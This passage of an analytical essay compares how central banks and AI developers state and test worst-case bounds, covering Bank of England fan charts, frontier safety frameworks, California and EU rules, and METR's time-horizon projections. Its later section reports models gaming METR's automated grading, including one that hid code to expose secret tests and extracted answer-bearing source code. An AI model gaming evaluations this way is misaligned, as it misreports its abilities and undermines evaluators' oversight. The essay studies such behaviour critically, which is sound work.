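| Three years | 40 | 3 |

The loss is smaller for a count of outcomes inside a band, but it is still substantial. Suppose eight of 40 outcomes fall outside a 90% fan, twice as many as expected. If the forecasts were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would have eight or more misses only about 4% of the time, so a tester would be right to suspect the fan. If the 40 forecasts carry only as much information as ten independent ones, the equivalent record is two misses in ten, and a well-calibrated forecaster would have two or more misses 26% of the time. Ten years of quarterly forecasts may therefore fail to expose a fan that misses twice as often as it should.

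Adding other countries' records provides less evidence than one might hope. All six central banks in Bernanke's comparison missed in the same direction at about the same time, so their records are closer to one independent miss than to six.

### The inflation miss of 2021–23

British inflation peaked at 11.1% in October 2022 and averaged 10.8% over the last quarter of that year. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) puts the error in the Bank's August 2021 forecast for that quarter at 8.2 percentage points, which implies a central forecast of about 2.6%.

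The August 2021 report shows the edges of the fan only as a drawing, but inflation clearly went far beyond them. For a symmetrical 90% band to stretch from 2.6% to 10.8%, its standard deviation would have to be

8.2 / 1.645 ≈ 5 points

The Bank's inflation forecasts were typically off by 0.6 points in 2015–19, both one and two years ahead. Even a fan chart with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, more than twice that error, would have reached only about 5.1%.

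With that illustrative fan, counting how often outcomes fell inside the range would treat 10.8% inflation the same as 5.2%, even though 10.8% had much larger consequences. In August 2021, the market path for the Bank's interest rate implied a rise of less than half a point over three years. The Committee raised it by 5.15 points, to 5.25%.

The Bank of England then kept forecasting too low. Since August 2021, inflation has averaged nearly 2 percentage points above the Bank's forecast from two years earlier, and wage growth nearly 3 points above. The evidence is limited, because the Bank had only 13 errors to study at the one-year horizon and five at the three-year horizon, and those five forecasts were all made within a year of each other.

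### A decent average record

Aikman and colleagues, several of whom work at the Bank of England, tested the fan charts over the period from 2004 to early 2025, which includes the inflation miss. They used percentile tests designed for outcomes that depend on one another over time and for fans with no bands outside the central 90%. They also tested all the forecast horizons jointly, in three versions that weighted near and distant quarters differently.

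The inflation fan charts passed all three versions of the test. The fan charts for economic growth failed two, although their near-term forecasts were well calibrated. The Bank's worst recent failure was therefore in forecasting inflation, where its fan charts had the better overall record.

These findings can be reconciled. A 90% fan should miss in eight or nine of the 85 quarters from the start of 2004 to the start of 2025. Inflation could stay outside the fan for two years in a row, and overall coverage would still be almost exactly right if it stayed inside in every other quarter. O'Brien and Szerszen found the same pattern in four banks' VaR records. Passing a test also means only that the errors weren't large enough to reject the fans, and at a three-year horizon 85 quarters contain about seven independent forecasts.

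Aikman and colleagues compared the fans with quantile regressions, which estimate each percentile of the forecast directly from indicators such as oil prices, inflation expectations and financial conditions. For inflation, the fans did better at almost every horizon but had no advantage in the extremes at three years. For economic growth, the regressions did better in the extremes at horizons of a year or more, but they failed all three joint calibration tests, so they were not an obvious replacement.

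Given the average record, someone who used every inflation fan over 20 years, and could absorb an occasional large miss, had reason to trust the 90% figure. But a government or company making one big decision in August 2021 needed to know how reliable the fan was as the economy reopened after a pandemic, with supply chains disrupted and energy prices rising. The Bank had almost no comparable past errors to judge that by.

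### Bernanke's case against fan charts

Bernanke recommended in April 2024 that the Bank drop its fan charts, mainly because of how it made and used them rather than how often outcomes had fallen outside them. He found that the Committee's adjustments to width and skew had little or no visible basis in data, and so gave "a false sense of precision". Past errors were a defensible starting point, but they did not account for changes in the economy, in the Bank's methods or in the kinds of shock that were likely.

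The charts for different variables were also not properly connected. When the Committee saw a greater risk of high inflation, it should usually have adjusted the fans for unemployment and growth too, but it did not do so systematically. Bernanke considered it impractical to make the fans consistent, because that would have required hundreds of simulations with different combinations of shocks. Few people used the charts, and news reports rarely showed them. Most of the journalists and market participants Bernanke interviewed thought the charts did little to communicate uncertainty.

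Bernanke suggested replacing them with a regular section on uncertainty that would cover the Bank's past forecast errors, the reasons for recent misses, and the main risks, possibly described using alternative scenarios.

Much of this is an argument against the Committee's adjustments, which the Bank could have removed while keeping the fan charts. A symmetrical chart based only on past errors, like the European Central Bank's, would have no unexplained skew. Bernanke answers that the Bank can publish the past errors, which contain the same information. A specialist can turn a list of errors into a 90% range, but most readers won't. Publishing only the errors also leaves the Bank without a range of its own that others can hold it to.

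Aikman and colleagues agree that the old charts mixed past errors with judgement, but they try to build better forecast distributions. They would use these to see how much of the likely range a set of scenarios covers. If every scenario had inflation between 2% and 4%, for example, but the distribution gave a 20% chance of higher inflation, the Committee would know that it had left out an important risk. As Aikman and colleagues acknowledge, the distributions would be only as good as the past data behind them. The distributions might therefore not have shown the risk of 11% inflation either.

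### Splitting an error into its causes

Bernanke also recommended that Bank staff regularly identify and explain their large errors. The Bank published its first Forecast Evaluation Report in January 2026. Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026) described the methods in *Learning from forecast errors* and released the code so that outsiders could use them.

Bank staff try to separate errors caused by faults in their models from errors with other causes, such as later revisions to official data, wrong assumptions about the path of something like energy prices, or new shocks to the economy. These categories overlap. The rise in gas prices was a shock, but it also made one of the forecast's assumptions wrong, since the gas price assumed in August 2021 for the third quarter of 2022 was 77% below the actual price.

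To measure the effect of a failed condition, staff put the actual path into a model and run the forecast again. For the 8.2-point error, they arrived at roughly these contributions:

| Cause | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|
| Energy prices | About 4 points |
| Prices of other countries' exports, with their usual effect on British inflation | Nearly 1 point |
| Larger effect of those export prices than usual | About 2 points |
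| Everything else, after the offsetting effect of higher interest rates | About 1 point |

The Bank attributes most of the error to energy and other global prices, which fairly describes where the inflation came from. But the error in the third row came partly from the Bank's models, because export prices fed through to British consumers faster and more fully than the Bank had assumed. Knowing the export prices in advance would not have corrected that. The energy estimate also depends on hindsight, because staff calculated it with a model whose treatment of energy they had improved after the event. Their 2021 model might have given a different figure even with the right energy prices.

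Failed conditions explain much less of the later forecast errors. For forecasts made between November 2021 and August 2022, energy prices fell further than assumed, which should have left inflation two years later below the forecast, but it was above. The Bank thinks workers sought higher wages to make up for higher prices, which pushed prices up again, and that companies and workers may have permanently changed how they set prices and wages. It has made its models of the labour market a priority. If staff had not separated the effect of failed conditions from other errors, they could have blamed the whole episode on the war in Ukraine and missed this second source of error.

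The Bank also compared itself with other forecasters. Over 2015–25, a simple statistical model that predicted inflation using only past inflation had errors about 20% larger than the Bank's one year ahead and about the same two and three years ahead. Outside forecasters did about as well as the Bank. These results are good evidence that the central forecast would have been hard to improve, but weaker evidence that the fan was wide enough, because a forecast range is supposed to allow for events that nobody can predict.

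The evaluation covers only the central forecasts, not the fan charts. It reports the size and direction of the Bank's errors but not how many outcomes fell inside the 90% band.

### Three scenarios and no central forecast

With a conflict in the Middle East disrupting energy supplies, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (April 2026) presented three scenarios and made none of them its central projection.

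| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak oil price, per barrel | $108 | $108 | $130 |
| Oil price in mid-2029 | $72 | $81 | $92 |
| Further rises in wages and prices in response | None | Modest | Strong and lasting |
| Peak inflation | 3.6% | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| Inflation in mid-2029 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Scenarios show readers what would cause high inflation, which a fan based on average past errors does not. They also let the Committee consider how it would respond in each case. In Scenario C, staff calculated that the Bank's interest rate might need to rise from 3.75% to about 5.25% by early 2027. Scenario C also assumes that a larger energy shock has a disproportionate effect on wages and prices, a lesson from 2022.

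But the Bank didn't assign probabilities to the scenarios. The closest it came was saying that Scenario C's first-year energy prices were in the upper tail of the range implied by options, contracts whose prices reflect how far traders think a price might move. This gives some indication of how unlikely those energy prices are, but not of how likely 6.2% inflation is, because inflation also depends on how workers and companies react.

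Like the Fed's stress-test recession, these scenarios have no stated probability, so nobody can check whether outcomes fall inside them as often as they should, and even a peak of 9% would not count as a breach. Aikman and colleagues could run that check on 20 years of fan charts because the charts gave a 90% range.

Staff could still put the actual path of energy prices into their models, as they did for 2022, and see how much forecast error was left. This would test the Bank's understanding of how an energy shock spreads, but not its judgement of how likely a severe one was.

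By July 2026 the Bank had gone back to a central projection with scenarios alongside it, according to that month's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026). Outsiders can again measure how far the central projection was from the outcome, but to measure coverage they would also need a range with a stated probability.

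## How AI developers and regulators state severe outcomes

Companies that build frontier AI models rarely publish ranges of outcomes with stated probabilities. Their safety frameworks, which guide how they develop and release models, define severe harm, describe the abilities that could let a model contribute to it, and set out safeguards for models with those abilities.

The numbers in these definitions are minimums, though they are easy to misread as worst cases. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The 10% unemployment in the Fed's scenario is the worst point the Fed considers, whereas OpenAI's figures mark where severe harm begins, so an AI-assisted pandemic that killed 20 million people would not contradict them.

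### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It builds a threat model for each area and sets two capability thresholds. A "High" model would significantly increase the danger from existing routes to severe harm, so OpenAI won't release it without safeguards. A "Critical" model could open a new kind of route to such harm, so OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. In cybersecurity, a model that could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets would be High. A model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help would be Critical.

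These thresholds are conditions for action, so no event could show them to be false. But OpenAI also judges whether particular models have reached them, and those judgments can be wrong. In November 2025 it concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, had not reached the High threshold in cybersecurity. This is an argued limit, and evidence that the model could automate such attacks would refute it.

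OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) made a weaker claim about a later model, Astra, saying only that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability. This would have been true even if Astra had turned out to be less capable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in further testing the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI classed it as Critical but argued that its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" after release. It gave no figure for the remaining risk.

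The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a broader approach.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It does not define the term by a number of deaths or dollars.

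Both companies are more exact about AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic would treat its threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain from more computing power and better methods, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). One of OpenAI's tests for Critical is a fivefold speed-up over 2024, sustained for several months. If AI tripled the pace of progress, it would cross Anthropic's threshold but not meet OpenAI's speed test. These statements are the easiest to check in either document, though anyone could confirm the acceleration only after it had begun.

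Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do at each threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It now recommends actions for the whole industry at each threshold, usually making a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. It has its own plans for each threshold, but says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

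Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the risk left after safeguards. Anthropic (2026) has described these reports as quantifying risk, but the policy doesn't require a number. In a separate assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rated alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as "very low". One reader might take that to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million, so nobody could later work out whether such judgements fail more often than they should.

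Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for biological and similar weapons if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" in reference scenarios. This test could be numerical, since expected harm is probability multiplied by damage, but outsiders can't apply it that way because the framework doesn't specify how much harm is severe.

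### Anthropic's higher biology threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. In 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had crossed only the lower threshold, and it later reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1.

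Under the policy, a model crosses the CB-2 threshold if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists, through every step from designing a weapon to spreading it. Such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, and "few" might mean hundreds. The baseline is what the team could have done with the best AI models of 2023.

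This is specific enough to be wrong, but nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle it, so Anthropic has to infer the answer from narrower tests. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that the judgement depended mostly on exercises in which experts and non-experts worked with the model. In those exercises, the model failed to supply good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. These failures bear on whether it could replace a specialist, but they show less about how much it could help a team that is good at spotting its mistakes.

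Anthropic is open about its doubts. It called the judgement on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards. It held its view of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

Anthropic revised the wording of the threshold in May 2026, shortly before Mythos 5. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes the earlier version as covering help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under that wording, Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 would have come close to conceding that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic says the new wording tracks the threat better, and replacing a scarce specialist may well be the step that matters most. But "not crossed" meant something different in June than it would have in April, and someone comparing the two judgements could easily miss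 that.

Anthropic took precautions against new weapons anyway. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues from this that the real decisions happen before a model clearly crosses a threshold. It proposes intermediate levels based on which obstacles to weapon-making the model has reduced. These levels would give outsiders a larger number of smaller judgements to check.

### California and the European Union

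California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a much lower threshold for catastrophic risk than OpenAI does. Its definition covers the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

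An attack that killed 500 people would therefore count as catastrophic under California's rules but not as severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI addresses this difference in a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for the Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

The words "single incident" also exclude damage that adds up across separate incidents. If criminals used a model in 1,000 unrelated attacks that each did $5 million of damage, the total would be $5 billion, but no attack would come near the legal threshold.

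SB 53 does not predict how likely such incidents are. It requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) says it remains unclear what would count as a violation. If a company has promised only to act "as appropriate", it may be hard to show that it broke its promise.

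The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code prescribes a method for assessing these risks but sets no threshold in deaths or euros. A company writes severe scenarios for each risk, models how they could lead to harm, and estimates the probability and severity of that harm in numbers or words. It then defines tiers of capability and justifies which ones it will accept, leaving a safety margin.

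The Code asks companies to allow for several kinds of error when they set this margin. The model may become more capable after the assessment, for example because someone gives it better tools, or the testers may have failed to elicit its full ability. The Code also asks companies to consider how accurate similar assessments have been, which requires some form of backtest.

The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. OpenAI deals with this by treating any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it assumes the model has. This approach is cautious, but it doesn't specify how far below a threshold a model must be before OpenAI will rule out a crossing.

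The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective computing power, which combines the computing used in training with improvements in method. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer and that it had no technique for predicting it confidently. The number was no use to Anthropic without a way to measure the buffer, even though it sounds more rigorous than "appropriate".

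Signatories must also explain why they consider a risk acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold. The list could help distinguish a mistaken forecast from one whose conditions had failed, a problem that METR's estimate raised. But companies send the explanations to the EU's AI Office and need not publish them in full.

| Document | Where severe harm begins | Form of worst case | What would show it wrong |
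|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Argued limit for each model | A model has abilities that OpenAI had ruled out, or its safeguards fail |
| Anthropic's policy | Existential threats and similar harms, no number | Argued limit for each model and overall | The same, for Anthropic's judgements |
| Google DeepMind's framework | "Severe scale", no number | Severe scenarios and argued limits | A model judged below a critical level adds severe harm |
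| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion, in one incident | Legal definition | Nothing, because it predicts nothing |
| EU Code | No number | Severe scenarios and argued limits, which companies supply | A company's estimate or explanation fails |

None of these documents requires a percentile like METR's 97.5%.

### An inability argument, premise by premise

A safety case can argue that a model is unable to cause some harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. No developer routinely produces full safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an aspiration and says they will be difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation because new abilities emerge as models grow. But companies have often argued in less formal documents that a model is unable to cause some harm.

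In the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), OpenAI reports that each of the past severe cyber incidents it reviewed had required three skills: finding advanced, exploitable flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI used three sets of tests related to these skills, consisting of hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and complete attacks on a simulated network. It considers excellent results on all three sets necessary but not sufficient for High capability.

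| Premise | What OpenAI argued | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Severe attacks of this kind need the three skills | Past incidents |
| Proxy task | A model with High capability would excel on all three tests | Reasoning about what the tests require |
| Elicitation | The tests drew out the model's full ability | Testers' efforts, with no proof that they succeeded |
| Measured score | The results fell short of High | Measurement and judgement |
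| Margin | Improvements after testing won't close the gap | No stated size |
| Severity | A model below High won't significantly increase severe harm | Assumed |

In its first premise, the argument assumes that disasters much larger than the incidents OpenAI studied would need the same skills. The 2017 NotPetya attack, often described as the costliest in history, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. That is far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so the incidents it studied can't have met that definition.

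OpenAI also assumes how much damage a model's abilities would cause, because all the tests measure only what the model can do. A model below High might help thousands of unskilled criminals carry out small attacks, and the damage could add up even if none of the criminals had all three skills.

OpenAI acknowledges that the proxy tests have weaknesses. The puzzles have fixed solutions and don't require running a long campaign. The web tests cover only one type of flaw. The simulated network is easier to attack than a real one because it lacks active defenders and clutter. A high score can therefore overstate the danger, so OpenAI doesn't treat one as proof of High capability. This makes the argument lopsided, because a low score supports the conclusion that the model is below the threshold but a high score doesn't refute it.

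The margin was also small. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 solved 27% of its hacking puzzles in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% three months later. In the system card, OpenAI predicted that its models would soon cross the threshold, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The argument may have been right about the model it covered, but it would have been a poor guide to later models.

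### Training a model to do its worst

Elicitation matters even more when a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then download the model, remove its safety training and teach it new skills, and the company can't take it back.

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the most harm an attacker could do with it. Its researchers trained a copy to stop refusing harmful requests. They then trained the copy to be as capable as possible in biology, with web browsing, and in cybersecurity, using hacking puzzles, and compared its performance with that of other models.

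The altered model generally did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below High in both areas. It did slightly better in biology than other open models, but added little to what was already available. OpenAI gave these results as part of its reason for going ahead with the release.

OpenAI's researchers looked for the most dangerous model within a limit on the attacker's skill and resources. Because they searched for a bad outcome as an attacker would, their result is a stronger basis for a worst case than ordinary testing. Breuer and colleagues use a similar method for banks, searching for the largest loss within a limit on plausibility.

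The estimate depended on that limit and assumed that no attacker would have a much better training method than OpenAI's, or more useful data. It also assumed that the tests were good stand-ins for real attacks. It was based on the tools of August 2025, but the weights will remain available as tools improve. Any mistake in OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3 carried over to the comparison with that model. The comparison with other open models measured only the added risk. If those models were already dangerous, gpt-oss-120b could be dangerous too without adding much.

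A one-time elicitation gives a lower bound on a model's ability, by the standard OpenAI later set in its Frontier Governance Framework. Deliberately trying to make the model dangerous should raise that bound, but doesn't make it an upper bound.

### Multiplying expert estimates

Some researchers do put numbers on the harm itself. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, published nine numerical models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in December 2025. Each one divides an attack into steps. Human experts, and AI models simulating experts, estimate how an AI system with a given test score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. In simplified form,

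expected yearly harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If an attack fails when any of its steps fails, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, each with five steps, and a successful attack does $10 million of damage. If attackers have a 60% chance at each step, about 8% of attempts succeed (0.6^5), and the expected harm is $78 million a year. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70%, about 17% succeed, and the expected harm more than doubles to $168 million. Similarly, modest errors in the same direction at every step can change the estimate by more than a factor of two.

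SaferAI also asks for the uncertainty in each estimate, because an expected value is not a worst case, and runs many simulations with different values. An assessor could state a percentile of the resulting distribution as a bound. That bound depends heavily on whether errors at different steps are correlated. Suppose experts think the probability of each of five steps is equally likely to be 50% or 70%. If their errors are independent, all five probabilities will be 70% in only one case in 32. But experts who have misjudged the AI system itself may be wrong about every step in the same direction, in which case all five will be 70% half the time. Experts who all start from the same test scores could easily make errors of this kind.

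Such a model lets people see where they disagree. A critic can change one number and see how much it matters, whereas an inability argument ends in a verdict that the critic must accept or reject. Researchers can also compare some of the estimates with records of real attacks, since attacks are common. They couldn't do this for engineered pandemics, where almost every number would have to come from judgement. But a model that multiplies estimates along a chain covers only the chains that someone has thought to include.

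### Risks the frameworks leave out

OpenAI gives the clearest rules for leaving a risk out. It fully tracks a risk only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm and tests can measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must not have been possible to cause in the same way with 2021 tools. OpenAI puts some other dangers, including nuclear weapons and AI systems that copy themselves and acquire resources, in a research category with weaker commitments.

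The rule about measurement is practical because a threshold that nobody can test for won't trigger anything. But it also means that a risk can go without full tracking because people understand it poorly. European bank supervisors made a similar choice when they left a loss of funding out of their pass mark, and Dexia failed because it lost funding. The rule about immediate or irreversible harm excludes damage that builds up slowly while people could still, in principle, stop it.

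Developers also put off testing some risks for reasons that don't show the risks are small. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now the company tests only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess. OpenAI's approach to harmful manipulation is still exploratory, and the company thinks monitoring after release will work better than testing beforehand.

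Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median score for identifying risks was 16%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had yet identified, because they worked from fixed lists of risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Without a stated tolerance, a company can't show that a scenario it left out was too unlikely or too mild to matter.

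These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more than it has promised. Stelling and colleagues used a standard that one of them had helped develop, and some of its criteria may suit older industries better than AI. But they found that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

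Anthropic has rewritten its policy since that assessment. Its Risk Reports must now state the criteria it uses to decide which catastrophic risks to assess, which gives critics something definite to challenge. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to list the risks it considered and rejected.

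## AI bounds and forecasts checked against what happened

The companies' documents rarely contain a number that events could contradict. METR's November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max does, because it gives a time horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes for April 2026, at a stated percentile. That date has passed, so readers can now compare the figure with METR's later measurements, though doing so is harder than it sounds.

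### How METR got to 13 hours and 25 minutes

METR had the model attempt 170 tasks, mostly in software, and had an estimate for each of how long a human expert would take. It then fitted a curve to the results. METR's curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is task length, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the estimate of h was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

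To look ahead, METR used a method called a bootstrap. It redrew its tasks and results at random many times, so that some counted twice and others not at all. From each redraw it recalculated both the model's time horizon and how fast OpenAI's models had been improving, which gave one projection:

future horizon = starting horizon × 2^(days ahead / doubling time)

METR also moved the starting point 60 days earlier, because OpenAI might have been using an equally capable model internally for two months before it released this one. The worst case for April was the 97.5th percentile of the projections.

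Different combinations of start and growth produce that figure. The time from the model's release on 19 November to mid-April is about 150 days, or 210 with the shift.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Horizon after 210 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 h 42 min | 7 months, METR's long-run trend | About 5 hours |
| 2 h 42 min | 4 months, METR's more recent trend | About 9 hours |
| 2 h 42 min | 3 months | 13.4 hours |
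| 5 h 50 min | Just under 6 months | 13.4 hours |

So OpenAI's models would have had to improve faster than either trend, or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have had to be much better than its central estimate. Without the 60-day shift, the third row would give about 8.5 hours, so more than a third of the worst case comes from a single judgement about what OpenAI might have had in-house.

METR used 20 hours as its more cautious limit and thought most other reasonable extrapolations would stay below it. It chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject, and said that confidential information it received later supported the 20-hour limit.

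To find the longest horizon its tasks could measure, METR scored a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes after METR removed seven tasks that looked faulty. The worst case was therefore close to the longest horizon the tasks could measure, and the 20-hour limit exceeded it.

### What METR measured by April

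In January 2026, two months into the forecast period, METR changed its task set, increasing the total from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed humans on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The change raised GPT-5's measured time horizon by 55% and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, but lowered those of two versions of the much older GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. METR had stated the bound on the old tasks and measured the outcomes on the new ones. If the change would have raised the bound by between 11% and 55%, as it did the horizons of the two recent models, the equivalent bound on the new tasks is between 15 and 21 hours.

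OpenAI's models stayed below even the original bound. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports that GPT-5.4, released in March, had a time horizon of about 5.7 hours. The figure rises to 13 hours if runs in which the model cheated count as successes. That is only about 25 minutes under the bound, and the 13 is rounded.

Models from other companies came much closer. In February, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, above the worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI. METR then found that an extra term in its curve-fitting had made every curve slightly too shallow, which inflated the horizons of the strongest models. Its correction in March lowered recent results by up to 20% and put Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, below the worst case.

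The estimate is this sensitive to small changes because the curve is shallow at the top. For Opus 4.6, β is about 0.6. If the model had succeeded at 55% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, a difference of one or two of the 31 long tasks, its time horizon would have been nearly 17 hours with the same β.

METR also tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same results. Using only unpublished tasks lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, and a rough correction for errors in the estimated task lengths gave 7 hours 38 minutes. Crediting the model with success on every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its time horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though this made its performance strictly better. The fitted curve no longer had to account for a few failures on easy tasks, so it could drop more steeply. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) writes that it makes little sense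 to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The gap between Opus 4.6's corrected score and the worst case is 12%.

In March METR also tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The best estimate is above the bound of 13 hours and 25 minutes, but the interval extends well below it. The equivalent bound on the new tasks might have been 15 to 21 hours, so the model may not have passed it.

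On the public record, METR's projection of 13 hours and 25 minutes held for OpenAI. The frontier as a whole probably exceeded it, though METR's tasks could not establish this. METR had used only OpenAI's growth rates and an OpenAI model as the starting point, and never presented the figure as a worst case for AI in general. But the dangers it was assessing, such as an AI system that acquires resources and runs independently of people, would be just as worrying if Anthropic had trained the model.

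### When the score depends on cheating

METR scores its tasks automatically, and models sometimes get a high score without doing the work. METR counts such runs as failures. In November 2025, it confirmed cheating in 14 of 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Counting those runs as successes would have raised the model's time horizon by about 40%.

| Model | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating counts as success |
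|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 2.7 hours | 3.8 hours |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours | About 13 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | 11.3 hours | Over 270 hours |

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its practice submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR also tried leaving out the runs with cheating, which gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR said it did not consider any of its three estimates a robust measurement.

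A run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Evaluators usually count the run as a failure, which assumes that it couldn't. For stating a worst case, this is the least cautious of the three options, because it gives the lowest estimate of the model's ability. Counting the run as a success assumes that the model could have done the task. Leaving the run out avoids both assumptions, but with Sol that removed all the results for several of the long tasks that matter most.

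METR concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, based partly on other test results from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI progress. The test results are independent evidence, but the trend is less helpful. Assessors measure new models to find out whether the trend has broken, and an assessor who uses the trend to interpret an unclear measurement will tend to conclude that it hasn't.

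METR published its findings on Sol in late June, after the period its projection covered. But it had allowed for the possibility that OpenAI has models in-house about 60 days before release, which in this case would be late April. If OpenAI already had something like Sol by then, whether the model stayed within the bound depends on how one scores the cheating. One way of scoring gives 11.3 hours, which is within the bound, while another gives 71 hours, which exceeds it.

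### Whether 20 hours was low enough

Besides the projection, METR's argument relied on the claim that even a 20-hour time horizon would be too low for AI to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive independently of people.

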